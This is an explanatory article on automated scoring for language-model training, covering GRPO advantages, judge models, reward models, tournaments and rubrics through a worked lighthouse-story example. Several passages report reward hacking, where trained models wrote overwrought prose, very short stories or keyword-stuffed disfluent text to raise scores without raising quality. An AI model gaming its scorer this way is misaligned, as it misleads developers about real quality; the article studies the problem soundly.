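# Automated scoring and judge models for open-ended tasks in AI training

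## How a score steers a training loop

Automated scoring uses a program to rate what a language model writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each possible next token is. Developers use automated scores to pick the best of several outputs and to change the weights so that good outputs become more probable. A program can check the answer to a sum, or code that comes with tests. A story or a research plan has many acceptable versions and no answer key, so its score has to be an estimate of quality, often made by a second language model.

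### The loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, which in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) means a rule for choosing actions. Here the actions are the model's outputs. Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt from a set of tasks. The policy writes several outputs for the prompt, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A scorer then gives each rollout a number. The scorer may be ordinary code, a reward model (a model trained on human preferences or ratings to output a number) or a judge (a language model that reads the output and states a score or a verdict). The final step either keeps the rollout with the highest score or changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

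Suppose the prompt asks for a 300-word story about a lighthouse keeper, and the story must include a broken radio. The policy writes four drafts, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1.

| Draft | What happens in it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The keeper lights the lamp and watches a storm pass. There is no radio. | 0.2 |
| B | One sentence mentions that the radio is broken. The rest is ornate description of the sea. | 0.4 |
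| C | The keeper repairs the radio overnight and warns a ship. The plot is clear and predictable. | 0.6 |
| D | The radio died years ago, and the keeper still reads the weather into it every evening. | 0.8 |

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind on real stories. Their policy was Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and their training set held 1,388 briefs, each paired with a human-written story. The policy wrote five drafts per brief, and the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored each draft on 18 dimensions. A run took about 48 hours on four A100 graphics processors and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. In a blinded comparison, readers preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original Qwen3.5-9B.

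A judge can compare drafts instead of giving each one a number. This is called pairwise scoring, while scoring one output alone is called pointwise scoring. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the judge reads two stories and picks the better one based on fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and substance. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) picks one draft in the group at random, gives it a reward of zero, and scores every other draft by comparison with it. The rest of the training loop is the same for pairwise and pointwise scoring.

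### Search and training

Keeping draft D and throwing the others away is a simple form of search called best-of-n, in which the system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The weights stay fixed, so if the same brief arrives tomorrow, the system has to write and score four drafts again. Training uses the same drafts and scores to change the weights, after which a single draft should be better on average. No user needs to see the training drafts, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about a prompt. They add that search gains less and less from extra outputs when the outputs tend to agree.

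A scoring mistake also affects more outputs in training than in search, where it spoils only one. In training, it changes the weights the model uses for every later prompt, and the altered model then generates the next batch of rollouts.

Some methods combine the two. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model with fixed weights criticise and revise its own answers several times, then trained a model on the final revisions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which a rule keeps the correct answers to maths questions and the model trains on those. It also compares training on answers drawn once from the starting model with training on answers drawn from the current policy. Both did about equally well early on, but the current policy's answers later gave clearly better results, presumably because the policy had by then moved away from the starting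 model.

### The score and the quality it stands for

A task is verifiable when a program can check its result. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 when the final answer to a maths problem matches the known answer and −1 when it does not. To keep the check simple, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite some of the questions. If an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten question asked for a + b + c, a whole number that code can compare without error.

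The lighthouse brief is open-ended, but code can check parts of it. It can count the words and search for "radio", and draft B would pass both checks. These checks cannot establish whether the radio matters to the story, or whether the story is any good. Requests like this are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 45.6% of prompts from OpenAI's customers were requests to generate text and 11.2% were requests to brainstorm, compared with 2.6% that were requests to answer a question from a supplied passage. One of the paper's example prompts is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

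On both kinds of task, the score is a proxy for the real goal. A correct final number is good evidence of sound mathematics, though a model can reach it by a bad argument. The gap between score and goal is wider for open-ended work. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that scores from reward models and judges "remain proxies for the intended objective". This concern predates language-model judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple reward function that roughly captures the task, but the robot may then maximise the function without doing what the engineer wanted.

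When Rajendhran and colleagues trained models towards the positive dimensions of their scoring list, the models wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Very short stories also scored too well, because they gave the judge fewer sentences in which to find faults. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without raising the quality the score was meant to measure.

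### The GRPO advantage

Training needs a rule that converts scores into changes of the weights. The one that matters most here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. A score of 0.6 is no guide by itself, because whether the policy should write more drafts like C depends on what it usually manages on this brief. An earlier method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict that usual level. GRPO does without the network and takes the average of the group instead. Each output's advantage is

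advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

For the four drafts the mean is 0.5, and the gaps from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared gaps average 0.05, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.224. Dividing gives:

| Draft | Score | Gap from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

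(Software that averages the squares over three instead of four gets ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

The update then raises the probability of each draft with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a draft gets the same push, so a weak sentence in D gains probability along with the good ones, and only many more groups can separate them. GRPO also discourages large changes in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to shift a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, often 20%, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, which gives a much steadier mean than four.

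If all four drafts score 0.5, every gap is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and all four advantages come out as zero. The scores therefore contribute nothing to the update. The same happens whenever all four scores are equal, whether they are 0.1 or 0.9. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that dropping the division does not help, because the gaps themselves are zero.

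Unanimous groups are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 maths problems and got 44% overall. *DAPO* discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. When this step was added to the method's other changes, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

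Judges' scores on a fine scale rarely tie exactly, but the same difficulty arises. The blogger kalomaze notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* that a judge with pass-or-fail criteria needs some rollouts that already succeed. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that story scores can grow more alike during training, which may stall progress. To counter this, they added the human-written story, which usually scores high, to each group but computed the mean and standard deviation from the policy's own drafts.

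Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested part of the formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives different prompts different weights, a "difficulty bias", and its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas in an even split every answer gets 1 or −1. But Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the multiplier on a prompt's whole update equals the standard deviation with division and its square without it. An even split therefore has the largest multiplier under both rules. The group with seven right answers has 66% of that multiplier with division and 44% without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) thus goes too far when it concludes that the formula puts most emphasis on prompts whose answers are nearly all right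 or nearly all wrong.

With judges, noise is the larger concern. Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 exactly the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the judge's scores for the same draft vary by 0.02 from run to run, the differences in the first set are mostly noise, but they produce as large an update as real differences would. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and tests it by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reward-model scores. The model's win rate on creative writing was 68.1% without the division and 61.1% with it. The error ranges overlap slightly, and another language model decided the wins, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the argument predicts.

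An error can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true value plus an error, and notes that the errors also enter the group mean. Suppose the judge overrates ornate prose by 0.3, so that draft B scores 0.7. The mean rises to 0.575 and the advantages become −1.65, 0.55, 0.11 and 0.99. Training now makes B more likely instead of less, and C loses most of its advantage although its score has not changed. Random errors largely cancel over many groups, but a bias toward ornate prose recurs in every group that contains an ornate draft. Training will therefore produce more ornate drafts, and the score may eventually keep rising after quality has stopped improving (overoptimisation).

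### Origins

The loop comes from work on learning from human comparisons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training the agent on it, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. Contractors ranked its outputs, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. That December, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with those of a language model guided by about ten written principles, but kept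 human labels for helpfulness.

According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, prompting a strong language model to act as a judge became common after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, at first for evaluation. Much of the effort in training then went to tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeekMath* still scored its maths answers with a reward model in 2024, while *DAPO* used a simple rule a year later, on the grounds that reward models invite reward hacking. More recent work applies the same training methods to open-ended tasks using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. In an early experiment that Wolfe describes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with its own rubric, and GPT-4o-mini scored the responses.

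## Choosing a scorer: code, reward model or judge

Scorers differ in what they need up front. Code needs a rule, a reference-based score needs a good example answer, and a reward model needs thousands of comparisons. A judge needs only a prompt, but each of its scores takes far more computing. Code is the natural place to start, because a model's estimate is unnecessary when a rule can determine the score.

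### Code checks

Code can count words, search for required ones and measure repetition. It takes very little compute and always gives the same text the same score, whereas a judge's reply can vary from run to run. If the lighthouse brief allows 270 to 330 words, for example, code can check that a draft is within that range and measure what share of its three-word sequences have already occurred earlier in the draft.

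| Draft | Words | Contains "radio" | Contains "broken" | Repeated sequences | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 291 | no | no | 1% | 0.2 |
| B | 304 | yes | yes | 2% | 0.4 |
| C | 297 | yes | yes | 2% | 0.6 |
| D | 288 | yes | no | 8% | 0.8 |

The search for "radio" correctly rejects A. A search for "broken" also rejects D, whose radio "died years ago". A 5% limit on repetition rejects D too, because the story returns to the same phrase every evening and code cannot distinguish a refrain from the output of a model stuck in a loop. Together, these checks reject the best draft and pass the ornate draft B. It is safer to set limits that only a badly damaged output would break, and to search only for words that any acceptable answer must contain.

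Code can fail in a similar way even when there is an answer key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested math-verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions by rule, on 168 answers. It agreed with human labels on only 6%. This overstates its weakness, because the test set contains only answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model had disagreed.

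Their training experiment is more informative. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 13.3 across several benchmarks before training. After training on problems whose answers are complicated expressions, it averaged 16.3 with math-verify as the scorer and 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, comparing each answer with the key. A small model built specially for such comparisons had agreed with people on 83% of the 168 answers, but training on its scores lowered the Qwen model's average to 9.5. A scorer with decent accuracy can therefore still be a bad one to train on. On problems with mostly numerical answers, training with each of the three scorers gave results within two points of one another, so code is adequate when a correct answer has one obvious written form.

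### Comparison with a reference text

When an open-ended task comes with an example of a good answer, called a reference, the oldest way to use it is to measure shared wording. ROUGE-L, a standard measure for summaries, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "The keeper mends the broken radio", then "The keeper eats the broken radio" shares five of six words and scores 0.83, while "He repairs his ruined wireless by morning" scores zero. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

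*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers in the 2010s used overlap scores as rewards for translation, captioning and summarisation. The systems raised their scores by putting relevant words in disfluent sentences. Researchers responded by mixing in ordinary training on human text and adding handwritten rewards. Later scores based on meaning reduced the problem considerably.

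*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefBERT, a scorer of this later kind with only 150 million parameters. It takes the reference followed by the policy's output and predicts a rating from 1 to 5, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75. Training minimised the squared error on about 19,000 rated answers. The researchers then used GRPO to train two small Qwen models with each of four scorers and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. One of the four scorers, GRM-llama-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter reward model that needs no reference.

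| Scorer used in training | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Training with either of the older measures made the models worse. PrefBERT nearly matched GRM-llama-3B, a reward model twenty times its size. It may have done better than its score in the table, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and human evaluators found the outputs of models trained with GRM-llama-3B long-winded.

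*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier version of the work by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which the prompt asks for 66 words in support of a petition to save *The Exorcist*. A 688-word reply got a human rating of 1, while a 58-word reply got a 4. ROUGE-L hardly separated them, giving the long reply 0.06 and the short one 0.08, and GRM-llama-3B scored the long one higher. PrefBERT gave the long reply 0.45 and the short one 0.82. This is a single chosen example, and a simple word count would have caught the long reply. PrefBERT's input also omits the prompt, so the word limit can affect its score only through the reference.

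The larger limitation is that a reference is only one of many good answers. If the human-written story for the lighthouse brief has the keeper repair the radio, C resembles it more than D does, even if D is the better story.

The policy itself can also act as the scorer. The survey by Yang and colleagues includes, among rewards that depend on a reference, the likelihood that the policy gives to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Suppose the reference has four tokens, and after one piece of reasoning the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring near zero just because they are long, is 0.75. If worse reasoning lowers the first probability to 0.1, the mean falls to 0.50.

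This takes one pass through the policy and no second model. It suits short answers that people can word in different ways, such as a diagnosis. For a 300-word story, most of the likelihood depends on the exact words the reference's author chose, so a plan for an equally good but different story scores badly. The score also shifts during training, because each policy update also changes the scorer.

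### Reward models

A reward model doesn't need a reference answer because it has already been trained on comparisons between responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual construction. Developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The score is the number at the last token of the text.

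The training data, however, consist of choices between two outputs. The Bradley-Terry model connects the choices to the scores. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

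The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning in isolation, and training does not guarantee that it marks the same quality on two different prompts. This is not a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group, but it makes a fixed cutoff such as "keep every story above 1.0" unreliable across prompts.

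The formula also assumes that all preferences fit on a single scale. If a third output scores −0.8, B beats it 73% of the time, and A must beat it 88% of the time. The preferences of readers who disagree about ornate prose may not follow that pattern. A prediction that A beats B 73% of the time also could mean either that about a quarter of readers firmly prefer B or that everyone finds the choice close.

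A reward model takes little compute to run because it generates no text. Its main requirement is training data (GRM-llama-3B learned from about 80,000 examples), and its scores become less reliable on outputs unlike those in the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* gives this unreliability as one reason for the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Aggarwal and colleagues say that a model that outputs a number without intermediate reasoning is of little use for improving reasoning and is easy to exploit.

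A small scorer trained for one job can beat a large general model. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation scorer with 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs of translations. For English into Chinese, it picked the translation people preferred 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It was well behind on translations into English, by 18 points when the source was Chinese. A model trained on human ratings of whether a source article supports a summary had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, against 0.50 for the best prompted language model. Human ratings are worth using to train a scorer when they exist for the exact task.

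### Judges

Often no such ratings exist, but a judge can start scoring without them. A pointwise prompt contains the brief, one draft and a scale, and code extracts the number from the judge's reply. A pairwise prompt replaces the scale with a second draft. Either prompt can include a rubric, which the next section covers.

The prompt usually asks for reasoning before the verdict, so that the score can depend on the reasoning. Judges can also be trained to reason first. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning on judging tasks with known verdicts. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and recheck whether a response was correct. Reasoning adds a few hundred tokens to each verdict, for every rollout in training.

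Pointwise judging needs only one call per rollout, but its scores tend to bunch together. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes groups in which every score falls between 0.8 and 0.9 as the policy improves. For one sample prompt, the judge scored each output several times, and its scores for the same output varied about as much as its scores for different outputs. When this happens, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise.

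Comparing two responses side by side is easier for a judge than scoring one alone, but it takes more calls. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, takes 56 calls.

### Tournaments

Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) had already set rewards by having responses to the same prompt compete. Zhang and colleagues compared five tournament formats by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips. Two other language models compared its plans with those from strong commercial models. Before this training, the Qwen model's plans won 16.4% of these comparisons.

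| Format | Rule | Comparisons for eight outputs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Each output meets one fixed opponent | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | Outputs with equal records meet, over three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Two losses eliminate an output | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor comparisons set the seeds, then one loss eliminates | 14 | 32.5% |
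| Round robin | Every output meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The anchor is the output the policy produces by always picking the most probable token. Seeding pairs the strongest output with the weakest, so two good ones are unlikely to meet early. The method came within half a point of the full round robin while using half as many comparisons. With 250 test requests in all, the gaps between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

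The final ranking then becomes a reward:

reward = 1 − rank ÷ (number of outputs − 1)

where the best output has rank 0. If the lighthouse drafts finish in the order D, C, B, A, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, exactly as they were with the judge's pointwise scores, which happened to be evenly spaced as well.

Ranks are always evenly spaced, though, so a judge that ranked drafts at random would still produce a full-sized update. Ranking therefore helps with the noise problem only if the judge orders drafts more reliably when comparing them side by side than when scoring them separately.

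ArenaRL's results suggest that comparing answers in a tournament works better than scoring each one separately. In the main travel experiment, the tournament method reached 41.8% and GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%. But the tournament judge also examined the reasoning and tool calls behind each plan, while the pointwise judge scored only the final answer, so the tournament format may not explain the whole gap. On three writing benchmarks, also scored by language models, the tournament method averaged 80.3 and GRPO averaged 73.6.

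*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns results into scores differently. The method shuffles the outputs into small groups, gives each winner a point and sends it to the next round, then repeats the whole tournament several times and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. If the four drafts go through three knockout tournaments, with a different opening draw each time and the better draft always winning, D collects six points, C two, B one and A none, and the rewards are 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. The order is the same as before, but C's advantage is now −0.11 instead of 0.45, so training pushes slightly against it. The update therefore depends on the tournament's scoring rule as well as on the judge's preferences. Three tournaments among four drafts also take nine comparisons, while judging every pair would take six, so the method saves comparisons only in larger groups.

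The test used long research reports, with eight rollouts per prompt. The results below are for each method after the first pass through the training data.

| Scoring | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five versions) | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
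| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

A single tournament uses fewer calls than pointwise scoring but takes five times as long, probably because each call contains two long reports and each round has to wait for the one before. The number of calls alone is therefore a poor guide to how long scoring takes.

The benchmark scores warrant caution. After a second pass, the score fell to 47.8 with three tournaments and rose to 55.0 with four, changes as large as the method's claimed advantage. The best of ten tournament settings ended at 55.1, compared with 50.6 for all pairs and 50.7 for GDPO, a pointwise method. The same Qwen model supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. The experiment does support the claim that comparing outputs beat most forms of pointwise scoring,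 though it took several times as much compute.

### Training a judge to match a teacher

Meta's RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model) improves the judge before using it. Aggarwal and colleagues set out the recipe, which builds on J1:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. In the main experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 responses to each maths problem.
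2. A stronger teacher model scores the responses. GPT-OSS-120B marked each one correct or incorrect, and the researchers balanced the two classes, which left 18,774 examples.
3. The future judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads each response, reasons about it and states a score. It earns a reward of 1 if the score matches the teacher's and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates its weights.
4. The trained judge scores new rollouts, and GRPO trains the policy on those scores. The judge's reasoning plays no further part.

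This makes judging a verifiable task, with the teacher's scores as the answer key. Facebook Research's results summary, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, reports that the policy gained 12 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics competition, even though the training problems had no reference answers. The trained judge was also a better scorer than a prompted GPT-OSS-120B.

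A judge's usefulness for training a policy depends heavily on which models wrote the responses it was trained on. Two further judges, trained with the same recipe on responses from other models, became more accurate on responses like those in their training data, but neither was much use for training the policy. Size matters too, since the 32-billion-parameter judge gained 10 points of accuracy from its training and a judge as small as the policy gained nothing.

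There is less evidence for open-ended prompts. RLLM matched or beat conventional reward models at following instructions, as judged by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. RLLM's own judge compared rollouts in pairs, and extra comparisons helped mainly on the hardest prompts. *Rewarding Creativity* uses fewer calls by choosing one rollout at random and comparing each of the others with it. For eight rollouts, this takes 14 calls if each pair is judged in both orders.

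Stories also have no known answer for the teacher to check against, as maths problems do. The teacher's rating of a story is a matter of opinion, and the recipe rewards the judge for reproducing that rating, including the teacher's mistakes. Exact matching is also crude on a long scale, because a judge that outputs 7 when the teacher gave 8 earns no more reward than one that outputs 1.

### Combining scorers

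For a task like the lighthouse brief, the obvious design is to use code for the hard requirements and a judge for the rest. The difficulty lies in merging the results. A weighted sum is the usual choice:

score = 0.2 × (1 if the radio is present, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × writing quality

Draft C has the radio and a quality of 0.6, for a total of 0.68. Suppose a fifth draft, E, has no radio but a quality of 0.9. It wins with a total of 0.72. Under these weights, any quality advantage above 0.25 outweighs the missing radio, so a policy in training will learn that fluent prose can substitute for following the brief.

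The more weight a requirement has, the more quality a response needs to make up for failing it. To ensure that quality can never outweigh a failed requirement, each requirement must weigh at least as much as the whole quality score. With five requirements, quality can then be at most a sixth of the total. Yang, Chen and colleagues add a format reward of 0 or 1 to a tournament reward between 0 and 1, which gives format the minimum weight needed. A malformed report that wins every round therefore scores about the same as a well-formed one that finishes last.

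Multiplying the check by the quality avoids the trade. E gets zero, so there is no need to call the judge for it. But if every draft in a group fails, their scores are identical and the group contributes nothing to training. Putting passing and failing drafts in separate bands solves this. A draft that passes gets 0.5 plus half its quality, and one that fails gets half its quality. C then scores 0.80 and E 0.45, and drafts that fail are still ranked by quality.

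A strict gate also makes errors in the check more harmful. With such a gate, the search for "broken" would put D at the bottom of the group. For this brief, code should enforce the length and the word "radio", and the judge should answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether the radio is broken.

Even without a missed requirement, a score's nominal weight can differ from its actual influence, because GRPO responds only to differences within a group. Suppose a judge's scores have a weight of 0.8 but run only from 0.80 to 0.84, while a repetition score with a weight of 0.2 runs from 0 to 1. The judge can then move the total by only 0.03, while the repetition score can move it by 0.2 and so largely decides the ranking. GDPO addresses this by normalising each component separately before adding them. In the *Tournament-GRPO* experiments, GDPO scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on criterion-by-criterion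 scores after the first pass, but after the second it scored 50.7 to GRPO's 41.2.

### Which scorer to use

| Scorer | What it needs | Cost of scoring eight outputs | What it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | An exact rule | Almost nothing | Meaning and quality | Length, format and required words |
| Small reference-based model, such as PrefBERT | A good answer for every prompt, and rated examples | Eight passes through a small model | Good answers unlike the reference | Explanations and summaries with reliable references |
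| Likelihood of the reference | A short reference answer | Eight passes through the policy | Other good answers, and flaws in the policy's own wording | Short answers with variable wording |
| Reward model | Thousands of comparisons on similar outputs | Eight passes, with no text to generate | Outputs unlike its data, and reasons for a preference | Very large numbers of outputs in a familiar domain |
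| Pointwise judge | A prompt and a capable model | 8 calls | Small differences between similar outputs | First attempts, and groups that vary widely in quality |
| Pairwise judge or tournament | The same, with room for two outputs in the prompt | 7 to 56 longer calls | Whether the whole group is good or bad | Groups whose pointwise scores bunch together |
| Judge trained on a teacher's scores | A stronger teacher and fresh outputs from the policy | As for any judge, after costly training | Whatever the teacher misses | Long training runs in which a prompted judge is unreliable |
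| Code gate followed by a judge | Requirements that code can check without error | 8 calls or fewer | Whatever the judge misses | Briefs that mix hard requirements with quality |

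## Writing rubrics that a judge can apply

A judge that gives the lighthouse story a single score may weigh plot, prose and the radio differently from one draft to the next. A rubric sets the weight of each criterion in advance. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and code combines the marks into a weighted score.

### The rubric score

Wanted qualities have positive weights and faults have negative ones:

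score = (weights of wanted criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of all absolute weights

Suppose draft C ends with a sentence telling the reader that patience saves lives. The judge scores it with and without that sentence.

| Criterion | Weight | With the moral | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broken radio causes a later event | 5 | met | met |
| An early detail prepares the ending | 3 | met | met |
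| The keeper makes a choice that costs him something | 2 | not met | not met |
| The story states its own moral | −4 | committed | avoided |
| Score | | 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 |

*RuACT* (2026) handles negative weights in the same way, by reversing the judge's verdict and using the absolute weight. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but even a blank page gets 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, because it contains no faults.

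An alternative formula subtracts faults from the positive points and divides by 10, which gives 0.4 and 0.8. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula in which a penalty deducts points when a response commits a fault but adds none when it avoids one. The same reasoning applies, because within a GRPO group only the gap between responses that commit the fault and responses that avoid it matters, and that gap is the same under either formula.

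### Wording a criterion

Vague wording causes more trouble than the arithmetic. One rubric in the work by Mehta and colleagues required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". After the rubric's author defined alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, the judge's verdicts were correct. The group's routine check has two steps. The author first grades a response by hand and compares the result with the judge's verdict. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too. Removing the moral from draft C tests the fourth criterion in this way.

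Criteria can also be too broad or too narrow. The usual advice is to test one thing per criterion, because a judge has no right answer for "the plot is clear and the prose is vivid" when only half of it is true. But Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting criteria too finely and aim for the smallest unit that still means something. If the lighthouse rubric gave separate credit for mentioning the lamp, the stairs and the fog, a draft with no plot could earn all three.

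They also tell rubric writers to restate what the user wants before writing anything. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

Rubric items about faults need careful wording, because an item worded the opposite way from its weight reverses the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two sample rubrics that each contain an item with a weight of −1. One item describes a fault, the failure to mention a medical risk. The other says the answer "must not" make a certain mistake. A judge would mark that item as met when the answer avoids the mistake, and code that treated the item as a fault would then subtract a point. For training, the researchers phrased such items positively ("the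 response avoids misinformation") and gave them positive weights.

### Generating rubrics from reference answers

Writing a rubric by hand for each of 20,000 prompts is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models do it in the medical and science experiment that Wolfe describes. Either o3-mini or GPT-4o read each prompt with its reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has separate criteria for the formula, the safe dose and the reason for the difference.

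The researchers tried two ways of using the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and code adds up the weights. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. They tested the trained models on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

| Scoring during training | HealthBench-1k score |
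|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 0.2489 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 0.3155 |
| One generic rubric for all prompts, explicit | 0.2472 |
| GPT-4o's rubric for each prompt, explicit | 0.2979 |
| GPT-4o's rubric for each prompt, implicit | 0.3194 |

The best rubric method beat the plain rating by 28%. But GPT-4o had access to the reference answers when it wrote the rubrics, and the judge giving plain ratings did not. A judge that compared each response with the reference came within 0.004 of the best rubric result, so most of the gain probably came from the reference answers. On a multiple-choice science test, the gaps between the leading methods were well within the margin of error.

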